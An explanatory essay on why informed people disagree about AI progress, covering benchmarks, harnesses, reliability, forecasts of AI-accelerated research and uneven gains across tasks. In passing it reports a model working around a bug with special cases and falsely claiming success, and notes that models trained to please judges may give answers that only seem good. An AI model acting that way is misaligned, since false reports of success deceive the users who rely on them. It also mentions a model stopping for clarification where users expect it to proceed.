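# Why informed people disagree sharply about whether AI models have improved

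## What it means to say that a model has improved

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, code and other output after training on very large collections of data. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, release new versions every few months and usually publish test scores to show that the new version beats the old one. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Governments, employers and schools plan around some view of how fast the technology is improving, but people who follow it closely disagree, often sharply, about whether the latest models are better than the previous ones.

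Some of that disagreement arises without either side being mistaken. One person may correctly find that a new model is no better for them and conclude that progress has slowed, while a colleague correctly finds that it can do what the old one could not and concludes that progress is fast. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) includes a post by Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, about a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Karpathy's example: OpenAI's free voice mode fumbles very simple questions, while the company's top paid coding agent, Codex, can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Both observations are correct, but they concern different systems doing different work, and Willison adds that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model.

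### Five senses of "improved"

Capability is the best a model can do when a competent user gives it clear instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Ethan Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Overhang* that two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, can "reliably do weeks worth of human work when properly guided and harnessed". That last condition matters because many users don't guide or harness a model properly.

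Behaviour is what the model does by default, when someone types a request and changes no settings. It can change independently of capability. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, describes Astra as better than earlier models at staying coherent during long tasks, but also as more likely to ask the user for clarification. OpenAI warns that Astra may therefore stop where the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on. The guide includes instructions that developers can paste in to make it persist, so the same model will behave quite differently for customers who use them and customers who do not.

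Reliability is how often the model succeeds, and whether a request that worked today will work again tomorrow. It can differ greatly from capability. If a model solves a task on 80% of independent attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, which is what matters to someone exploring what is possible. But it has only about a 33% chance of solving it all five times, which matters more to someone who wants to leave the model running unattended.

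Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared accuracy with reliability in 15 models released from early 2024 to mid 2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, injected technical faults and asked each model how confident it was in its result. Accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability score, which rose moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on a broader set of assistant tasks. Some aspects of reliability improved noticeably, including the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate. They tried only one harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) on each test, and another might have produced different results.

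A model can also improve in how it feels to use, which includes its speed, tone and formatting, and how easily people can get it to work at all. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, sorted 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face, a site from which people download models. Usability came up 397 times, while what the models could do came up 135 times. Access and licensing alone accounted for 137 mentions, nearly twice as many as performance on core tasks. People who install a model themselves face obstacles that a ChatGPT subscriber never meets, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary chatbots.

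In the last sense, a model has improved if the user gains more time or value from it, after subtracting all the time and money spent using it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) examines the popular claim that models do professional tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than people. That figure counts only the time and money spent running the model, not the hours a person spends specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work. A much more capable model may save its user nothing extra if every line still needs checking.

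An invented case shows how these can differ. A town planning office uses an AI model to summarise residents' objections to building applications. Each month a clerk handles forty short applications, and a surveyor spends sixteen hours on one very long file. The office then switches to a new release. Unlike the old model, the new one can process the whole long file, and the surveyor's work falls to four hours. But on the short applications it asks more questions, writes longer summaries and misses an objection slightly more often, so the clerk spends an extra ten minutes checking each one.

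The model has become more capable but less reliable on routine files, and the clerk now thinks less of the product. The office saves twelve hours a month and loses six hours and forty minutes, a net gain of just over five hours. If it handled eighty short applications instead of forty, it would lose time overall with the same model.

### The layers between a model and its user

The most basic part of a model is its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to an input. A snapshot is a version of a model whose weights do not change. OpenAI tells developers on its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that they can lock in a snapshot "so that performance and behavior remain consistent".

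Product names are less specific than snapshots. "GPT-6" covers several models of different strength and price, including Astra and the cheaper Luna. According to a July 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, "gpt-5.6" is an alias that sends requests to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". A company can later point an alias at a different model, so two people who name the same product may have used different weights.

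Even with identical weights, results depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model thinks before it answers. Astra has five levels, from "low" to "max", and some smaller models in its family can also run with none. Higher effort takes more time and uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that developers bill by. A published score at maximum effort and a user's impression at low effort can therefore differ even though both accurately describe the same snapshot.

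The harness often makes a bigger difference. In a February 2026 guide in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Mollick compares it to a horse's harness, which lets the horse pull a cart. In a chat window, his example model, Claude Opus 4.6, could answer questions, search the web and write some code. In the coding tool Claude Code, the same model had a virtual computer and a terminal, and could build and test a website from start to finish. Mollick also gave three chatbots a similar request. ChatGPT and Claude produced working spreadsheets and slides, while Google's Gemini site produced neither, although he judged Google's underlying model to be just as good. In July, Willison (2026) noted that Mollick's guide now centred on agents, and that it no longer listed Gemini because Google had no established agent product.

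There may also be a router between the user and the model, which is software that decides which model answers a request or how much reasoning it uses. At the time of Mollick's guide, a person who picked "GPT-5.2" in ChatGPT got an automatic mode that chose among models ranging from very weak to very good, and it often chose a less powerful one. How much of this the user can override depends on the subscription tier. For $20 a month, users got access to stronger models and could select them by hand. Mollick thought that when someone posts an example of AI doing something stupid, they have often used a free model or not selected a better one. The menus and model names have changed since then, but these layers still exist.

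### How tests produce a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Its builders write or collect the tasks, give each one a correct answer or an automatic check, run each model on them and report the share it solves. In τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, the model acts as a customer service agent who must change bookings or issue refunds according to company policy. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the same models' accuracy rose significantly.

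Chance also affects a score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, start from the standard formula for the uncertainty of a score *s* on *n* tasks:

standard error = √( *s* × (1 − *s*) / *n* )

For a model that solves 80% of 165 tasks, the size of the other benchmark in the reliability study, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Two models near that level would need to differ by roughly 9 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, assuming the two scores are independent. With 26 tasks, the gap would have to be about 22 points. Akhtar and colleagues use a more cautious version of the formula, which widens these margins. A three-point gain in a launch announcement may be real, but the score alone cannot establish that on a small test.

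A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that further gains hardly show. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as the point where the leading models' scores are within the margin of error of one another and near the highest score achieved. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, or only that the test can no longer separate them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, several models have passed 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 because their developers did not report one. Developers often choose to report harder tests instead, though they may have other reasons to leave a result out.

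Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, turns a test of skill partly into a test of memory. Margondai and colleagues cite a check on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Researchers gave models only the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the fault. The models named the right file far more often for projects in the benchmark than for projects outside it, which suggests that the benchmark's projects were in their training data.

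A private evaluation is a test whose questions, and sometimes results, are not public. Secrecy makes the questions less likely to leak into training data, but it prevents outsiders from inspecting them or repeating the test. Secrecy may do little to prevent saturation, because Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. But that comparison is weak, since only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

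Many people rely instead on a vibe test, an informal trial of a model on their own prompts, judged by their own criteria. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them AI experts or technical practitioners. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The survey shows that people who know the benchmarks well also judge models in other ways, though it cannot show how common vibe testing is among the general public.

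### Disagreements about words, facts and importance

Some disputes over progress arise because people use "improved" in different senses. A surveyor in a planning office may say that the model has improved, meaning that it is more capable, while a clerk there says it hasn't, meaning that an ordinary file takes no less time than before. Both claims can be true, and the two may have nothing left to argue about once each says which sense they mean and which product and setting they used.

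Other disputes are about facts. Suppose the clerk and the surveyor agree to talk only about reliability on short applications, but the surveyor doubts that the new model misses more objections than the old one. They can find out who is right by running both snapshots several times on the same files, with the same harness and reasoning effort, and having someone count the missed objections without knowing which model wrote which summary.

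A third kind of dispute arises when people agree on the facts but differ about which ones matter. Itzhak and colleagues point out that two people can run the same prompt, weight similar criteria differently, and prefer different answers even when both are correct. To test how far a change of user and task can shift a verdict, they rewrote standard coding problems to suit several invented users and had a language model judge the answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, the win rate in a comparison of GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o went from 9% on the original problems to 94% on the personalised ones, so the preferred model flipped. With neutral rewording, the win rate was 8%. The language model only simulated the users' judgments, so these figures don't measure what real beginners would choose.

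More testing alone cannot settle this kind of dispute, because the answer depends on what the model is for. Even if the head of the planning office knew every number, they would still have to decide whether saving five hours a month justifies a higher risk of overlooking a resident's objection.

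## Four views of recent progress, each at its strongest

Informed people tend to take one of four views of the latest models. Some think improvement is large and speeding up. Others think test scores rise faster than usefulness. A third group thinks the products they pay for have got worse, and a fourth thinks the other three are mostly describing different systems and different work. The views overlap, and one person can hold two or three of them about different products.

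### Improvement is large and speeding up

People who hold this view often start with mathematics, because outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) credits a research system built by the company, which ran a non-public Anthropic model.

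The theorem covers algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question by reading parts of a very large random input. If a quantum algorithm makes *T* reads, the probability that the algorithm answers yes is given by a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. By the theorem, as long as this polynomial still varies noticeably, at least one bit of the input has a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can find and read such bits one at a time until the polynomial is almost constant and the answer is clear. On most inputs this takes more reads than the quantum algorithm needs, but not exponentially more.

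The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he has not yet understood the proof himself, but he gives two reasons to believe it. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has certified it, and human experts have read and understood it. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. He does not know how much of the result came from PSI's harness and how much from the model.

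The proof was one of many that autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems remain hard even when a good approximation would be enough (Aaronson, 2026, *Shtetl-Optimized*). Later in October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By 25 November Aaronson (2026) had two more proofs to report in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*: the Riemann hypothesis, which "already feels like last week's news", and VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem.

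Aaronson was most shocked by a result about multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers. The work grows in proportion to *n* raised to some power, and OpenAI proved that this power is exactly 9/4 for the best possible method. Doubling the size of the grids then multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method that students learn. Aaronson had never expected proving any lower limit above 2 for this power to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

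Users can have a poor experience despite these gains in capability. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, told him that OpenAI's paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

Aaronson also objects to how sceptics argue. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on what should alarm them, such as AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Now that this has happened, he says, some people reply that nobody ever doubted it and name some other feat as the real test. If people change the standard after every success, no result can count as evidence of progress.

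A run of proofs shows large gains, but the claim that progress is speeding up needs a further argument. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, offered one when he changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

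The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that he finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this weakness matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want proofs mainly for the understanding they bring, whereas an AI company wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and will use one that works whether or not it advances theory. Much of AI research consists of persistently trying well-defined ideas and combining known ones, which current models do very well.

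If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of models helps to produce the next one sooner. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic looking for this effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded the company's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Patel cites the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI researchers who used internal coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

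METR's estimate surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. METR had guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, had a mathematical model of how AI would accelerate its own development. Less than three months before that update, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

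All the update's contributors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, even the most bullish contributor, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought there was only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved its forecast for a related milestone, AI that can replace a company's software engineers, more than a year earlier. The group warns that its modelling may contain errors but thinks they are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

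Much of this rests on METR's work on one company. Lifland and colleagues call that work their biggest single source, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also relies on it to argue that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than several independent studies would be. METR has other evidence from its tests of public models, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

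A person can accept much of this without expecting superintelligence next year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would lead to AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave it about a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that governments should be worried at either probability.

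### Scores rise faster than usefulness

In spring 2025 Dean Valentine, who had started a security company with three friends, set out this view in an online post that drew dozens of replies. The models it discusses are long out of date, and it is evidence only about the period from mid-2024 to early 2025. But it remains useful because Valentine described a real product, a test and several competing explanations.

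The company's software scanned large code bases for security flaws, to replace some of human testers' work. In mid-2024 the team switched parts of the product from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results on the company's internal benchmark immediately began to saturate. The new model made fewer basic mistakes and was better at describing flaws and judging their severity.

The team then tried nearly every major release that was presented as an improvement. Claude 3.6 brought a minor gain and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. No other model made a significant difference to the internal benchmark results or to the developers' success in finding new bugs. That included OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The scanner got much better, but Valentine attributed this to ordinary engineering. Most of the other start-up founders Valentine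 spoke to, in different industries, also said that new models had good benchmark scores but did a mediocre job in their products.

Valentine offered three explanations. The first was that AI companies were cheating by training models on test answers. High scores bring them investment, staff and prestige, and nobody had ever faced a fraud case for doing this. Valentine guessed that cheating was only part of the explanation.

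Alternatively, the tests may have measured the wrong thing. An IQ score is informative partly because people do not train for IQ tests, whereas AI developers train models with benchmarks in view. Most benchmarks at the time also consisted of short, self-contained puzzles, while Valentine's product required a model to navigate a code base too large to read at once, work out how an application was meant to be protected, and understand the code well enough to see where that protection failed.

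Finally, the models might have been capable enough but too prone to making remarks that sound clever. Security engineers at large companies already had more alerts than they could handle, so they wanted to hear only about flaws that affected live software. Models followed instructions to report only those flaws sporadically. They kept reporting "potential" problems, as if a developer had asked for comments in a chat window. This is a minor nuisance in conversation, but it can ruin the result in a system that feeds the output of one model call into the next.

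Some of the best replies concerned the charge of cheating. One reader pointed to a private benchmark run by the search company Kagi that ranked models much as the public tests did. Another answered that Kagi's questions were also short puzzles, and that nobody disputed the gains on those. A Google DeepMind employee who had investigated an alleged leak said the company tried hard to keep test items out of its training data. But the employee also said that developers, including Google DeepMind, tuned their models to well-known benchmarks, and that scores had mostly stopped predicting usefulness.

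Other readers questioned Valentine's test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might already have saturated the internal benchmark, and a harness built around one model can disadvantage another. A reader who did similar security work had seen the same pattern, but could not tell whether the reasoning models lacked the ability or needed different prompts. Developers might also have invested less in security than in general programming, in which case Valentine's results would be weak evidence about other fields. A consultant, by contrast, reported that within about six months AI had gone from a topic for an hour's staff training to a tool that could automate roughly half of the firm's work.

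In the discussion, Valentine conceded that Claude 3.7 was the company's main model and was better than its predecessor, though the improvement was smaller than in earlier upgrades. Valentine edited the post because the original wording exaggerated the difficulties, but still thought that performance was levelling off below that of a human professional.

The specific finding is now out of date. By April 2026, Andrej Karpathy was saying that the best coding agent OpenAI offered to paying users was good at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities. Valentine had also planned to judge future progress by long tasks such as playing Pokémon, in which a model must remember what it learned half an hour earlier. One reader replied at the time that Claude 3.7 already played far better than earlier versions. Erdil now expects AI in 2027 to beat any game sold on Steam, a large online store.

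In July 2026 the AI entrepreneur Yuchen Jin remarked that for 95% of daily uses, Jin would be unable to tell in a blind test which model wrote which answer. A user who cannot distinguish models in most daily use can believe every published score and still have little reason to care about the next release.

A reader of Patel's November essay who used AI all day at work made a similar objection, writing that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants much of this. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor, and that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He disputes only that progress must therefore be slow, since GPT-6 still does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did.

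Developers' choices are a different kind of evidence. In October 2026 The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported that developers were losing interest in the strongest models. 李's *AI模型遭遇消费降级*, a Chinese-language article that credits The Information, gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models. The top ten high-performance models' share of use fell from 55% in early 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies increasingly send routine work to cheaper models and save the expensive ones for the hardest tasks.

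EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) similarly reports that a 10-point rise in a model's intelligence score is now associated with 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. The article does not say who made the estimate or how, so it adds little evidence.

These figures fit the view that extra capability has become less useful to the typical customer. They also fit the view that progress is fast, because cheap models have improved enough to take over work that once needed the best ones. Developers are still interested in new models. In *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, Cawley (2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel showing that most of its AI traffic runs on models less than two months old.

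### The product I pay for got worse

The third view usually comes from subscribers who chose a product because it did a certain job well. Some weeks later, under the same name and often at the same price, it gives shorter answers, reaches its usage limit sooner or no longer offers the model they preferred. It doesn't matter to them whether the company changed the weights, the router or the limits, because they bought the whole service and it now does less.

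The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) gathers a week of such complaints from the discussion site Reddit in August 2026. Users of the search tool Perplexity said its answers had become lazy and its file handling much worse. A paying ChatGPT customer used up a five-hour allowance for Codex in less than an hour. Others accused Google of abandoning the Gemini model they liked best. The blog exists to document AI's downsides, so its selection shows what people complain about but not how common the complaints are.

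The best argument for taking users' complaints seriously is that regular users are well placed to notice changes that company tests miss. Someone who gives a product the same kind of work every day remembers in detail what it used to do. A company can test a snapshot before launch with fixed settings and tasks, but that test won't detect later changes to the router, the default reasoning effort or the instructions the company adds to each request. Those changes can make a customer's results worse while the snapshot's score stays the same.

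Even a test of the full product can miss a narrow fault. Suppose an update makes a chatbot mishandle one type of spreadsheet, which appears in one request out of every 200. A test with 165 randomly chosen requests has a 44% chance of containing no such spreadsheet. If it contains one, a single extra failure is well within the margin of error. But a bookkeeper who uploads twenty of these files a day will probably notice the fault the same day. Among millions of customers, almost every narrow fault will affect someone who does that kind of work all day.

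A reply to Valentine's post shows both the appeal of this view and its difficulty. A hobby programmer had made fast progress with Claude 3.7 for a few days, and then the model suddenly seemed to get stuck. It added special cases around a bug instead of fixing it, or rewrote the old code and claimed success. Another reader suggested that a long argument in one conversation can trap a model in a bad pattern, but the programmer was already starting a new chat each time. The programmer admitted that the project had also grown, which could have made the work harder even if the model had not changed.

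People who hold this view can accept that the programmer's case proves nothing and still think it unreasonable that complaints are usually treated as baseless when the customer cannot prove them. The company has the old version, the logs and a record of every change, while the customer often has none of these and cannot go back to last month's product to compare.

### The parties are looking at different things

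In the April 2026 post that compared a fumbling voice mode with an agent that can restructure a code base, Karpathy gives two reasons why people misjudge each other. The first is that they used different products at different times. He says many people tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in 2025 and let it shape their opinion of AI too much. They share videos of the voice mode, which runs an older model, failing on questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

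The other reason applies even to people who pay $200 a month. Karpathy describes recent gains as "peaky", meaning concentrated in highly technical work such as programming, mathematics and research. Responses to ordinary requests for search, writing or advice have improved less. Someone who uses the best available model only to draft emails can therefore fairly report a small improvement.

He gives a technical and a commercial cause for this unevenness. The technical one is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can run code against a set of tests, so a model can practise on a huge number of programming problems without waiting for a person to mark its answers. No similar check exists for a condolence letter or career advice.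 Human judges are slow and often disagree, and a model trained to please them may learn to write answers that only seem good.

The commercial cause is that businesses pay a great deal for programming and other technical work, so AI companies assign most of their staff to making models better at it. Karpathy thinks they have given search, writing and advice lower priority because these bring in less money.

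People who pay for the best agents and use them professionally in technical fields, by contrast, have watched them finish programming work that would normally take days or weeks. Karpathy jokes that this group suffers most from "AI Psychosis" because the improvements they have seen are staggering. A post he was answering made the stronger claim that how much AI awes a person is perfectly correlated with how much they use it to code. Karpathy also passes on a suggestion that OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular with the general public, may have caused such a stir because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agentic models.

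Karpathy's account explains much of the disagreement with few assumptions, and it does not require either side to be foolish or dishonest. But it is based on what he saw in his own social media feed, and some cases do not fit it. Valentine's team was technical, paid for its models and tested new releases on professional work, yet still found little improvement in early 2025. Subscribers who say that a product has declined are comparing it with an earlier version of the same product, so differences between free and paid products cannot explain their complaint.

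People who accept the account can also disagree about what it implies for the future. If training works best where a computer can check the answer, progress elsewhere might stay slow. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measurable ones, and that Patel overlooks this work. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He adds that improvements in learning methods tend to spread from one task to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to work for many other tasks.

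### Where the four views part

Much of what these people say is compatible. A model can prove a famous conjecture, make little difference to someone's emails and reach customers through a product that has become worse. They still disagree on several points:

- How much a breakthrough in mathematics or programming reveals about progress in ordinary work.
- Whether gains in fields with checkable answers will spread to writing, advice and office work, and how soon.
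- Whether a person who sees no improvement has found a limit of the model, or has used a weak version, an unsuitable harness or poor instructions.
- Whether developers choose cheaper models because the best ones no longer offer them much, or because the cheaper ones have improved so quickly.
- Which evidence should count for more when a company's tests show no decline and its regular customers report one.
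- Whether the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic is as large as it appears, and whether it will continue.
- How much disagreement would remain if everyone tried the same snapshot, with the same settings, on the same tasks.

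## Different tasks show different amounts of progress

Two people can use the same model, report their results honestly and still disagree about how much it has improved, because each is averaging over different work. To see why, divide a person's use of AI into kinds of task. For each kind, multiply its share of that person's use by the change in how often the model succeeds, then add up the results:

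experienced improvement = Σ ( share of use × change in success rate )

Suppose a new release raises success at agentic coding, in which the model writes and tests code on its own, from 40% to 80%, and success on everyday questions from 90% to 92%. For a programmer whose use is 70% coding and 30% questions, the overall success rate rises by 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 2 = 28.6 percentage points. For an office worker whose use is 5% coding and 95% questions, it rises by 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.9 points. Both figures are correct, though the programmer's gain is about seven times as large. A benchmark average also depends on the mix of tasks its builders chose, which may resemble neither person's work.

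Some of this gap comes from measuring progress in percentage points, since a success rate of 90% can rise by at most ten points. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard curve on which the same underlying improvement adds the most points when success is near 50% and few when it is already high. In the example, coding success rises from 40% to 80%, which is a sixfold increase in the odds of success. The same increase in odds would raise success on everyday questions from 90% to about 98%. Someone who only codes would then see a gain about five times larger than someone who only asks everyday questions, even though the underlying improvement was the same.

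The formula also counts every request equally, though a lawyer may care more about one contract than fifty emails. Weighting requests by hours or money can change the result a lot.

### Long tasks magnify small gains

The gap grows when some tasks take many steps. Suppose the old model gets each step right 95% of the time and the new one 99%. On a one-step task, the gain is 4 points. On a task where all 20 steps must go right, the old model succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and the new one about 82% (0.99²⁰), a gain of 46 points.

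Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to work out how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps that the model can finish with an overall success rate *s* is approximately:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets 95% of steps right can complete a task of about 14 steps half the time. At 99% the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Someone who follows short tests may therefore see a plateau while someone who gives agents long jobs sees rapid progress.

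These calculations assume that steps are independent, that the success rate per step stays constant, and that a single error ruins the task. These assumptions often don't hold for real models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model answering without reasoning first had made a mistake in more than half its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, these models made more errors afterwards, but models that reasoned before each answer did not. All the models tested are now old, but the experiment shows that one error can make the next more likely.

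A longer task can also make its early steps harder. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two open reasoning models, in which one version of each task had twice as many steps as the other. Accuracy on the shared steps was always lower in the longer version. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. If this effect lowered the old model's success per step in the example from 95% to 93%, the model would complete only 23% of 20-step tasks.

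The gap between models also depends on whether they can notice and repair their errors. If the old model fixes four out of five of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. If both models fix four out of five mistakes, they complete 82% and 96%, so the gap between them shrinks from 46 points to 14.

The harness can supply some of this checking. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes one that gives a model a single subtask at a time and audits the result before moving on. This harness raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a test of long computer tasks, but only from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work. It also plans the subtasks and keeps a record of progress, so checking may not explain the whole gain. However, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites evidence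 that models asked to check their own answers sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones.

Researchers still disagree about how failures accumulate in real work. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he had instead accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as the task continues.

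Zhao objects that METR's success curve cannot establish that agents become less likely to fail late in a task. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task but is high on some tasks and low on others. Most of the long tasks it completes will be ones with a low failure rate, so the curve will flatten at long durations, just as it would if the failure rate fell during each task.

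The dispute matters most to people who need very high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore can't tell from the 50% horizon how much work it can safely hand over.

### Where progress has been fast and slow

Measurements from 2026 show large differences between kinds of task. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave six of Google's Gemini models nine tests adapted from human intelligence tests. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Here are five of the tests and three of the models:

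| Test | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46% | 87% | 97% |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29% | 53% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53% | 53% | 80% |

Someone who used the two Flash models for word puzzles would have seen a 41-point gain from the first to the second, while someone who used them to find missing parts of pictures would have seen none. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest that the models' weak visual skills come from a limit in how they are built. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because scores on the picture puzzles eventually caught up with scores on the written ones, and the missing-part score rose to 80%. Each of these visual tests has fewer than 50 questions, so the margins of error are wide. The last column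 is also for a larger type of model than the first two.

Progress can also be uneven within programming. *AutoLab* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer models from Chinese developers on 36 research and engineering tasks, using the same harness. Three of the newer models improved modestly overall, while Qwen 3.6 Plus did worse than its predecessor. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored well at developing machine-learning models but at or near zero in several other categories, including CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's graphics chips. MiMo v2.5 Pro improved at model development and overall but got worse at CUDA. A CUDA programmer who upgraded to it could correctly say that the new release was worse for their work.

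The factual knowledge of AI models has grown. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tests nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on how well they state facts about 200 subjects. The score combines the accuracy of a model's statements with how much of the available information they cover. It rose from 0.135 to 0.443, but some newer models scored below older ones. Most of the gain came from covering more facts, which the later models did with slightly lower accuracy per statement. A user who wants a full account of a subject would therefore notice more improvement than one who mainly wants to avoid false statements.

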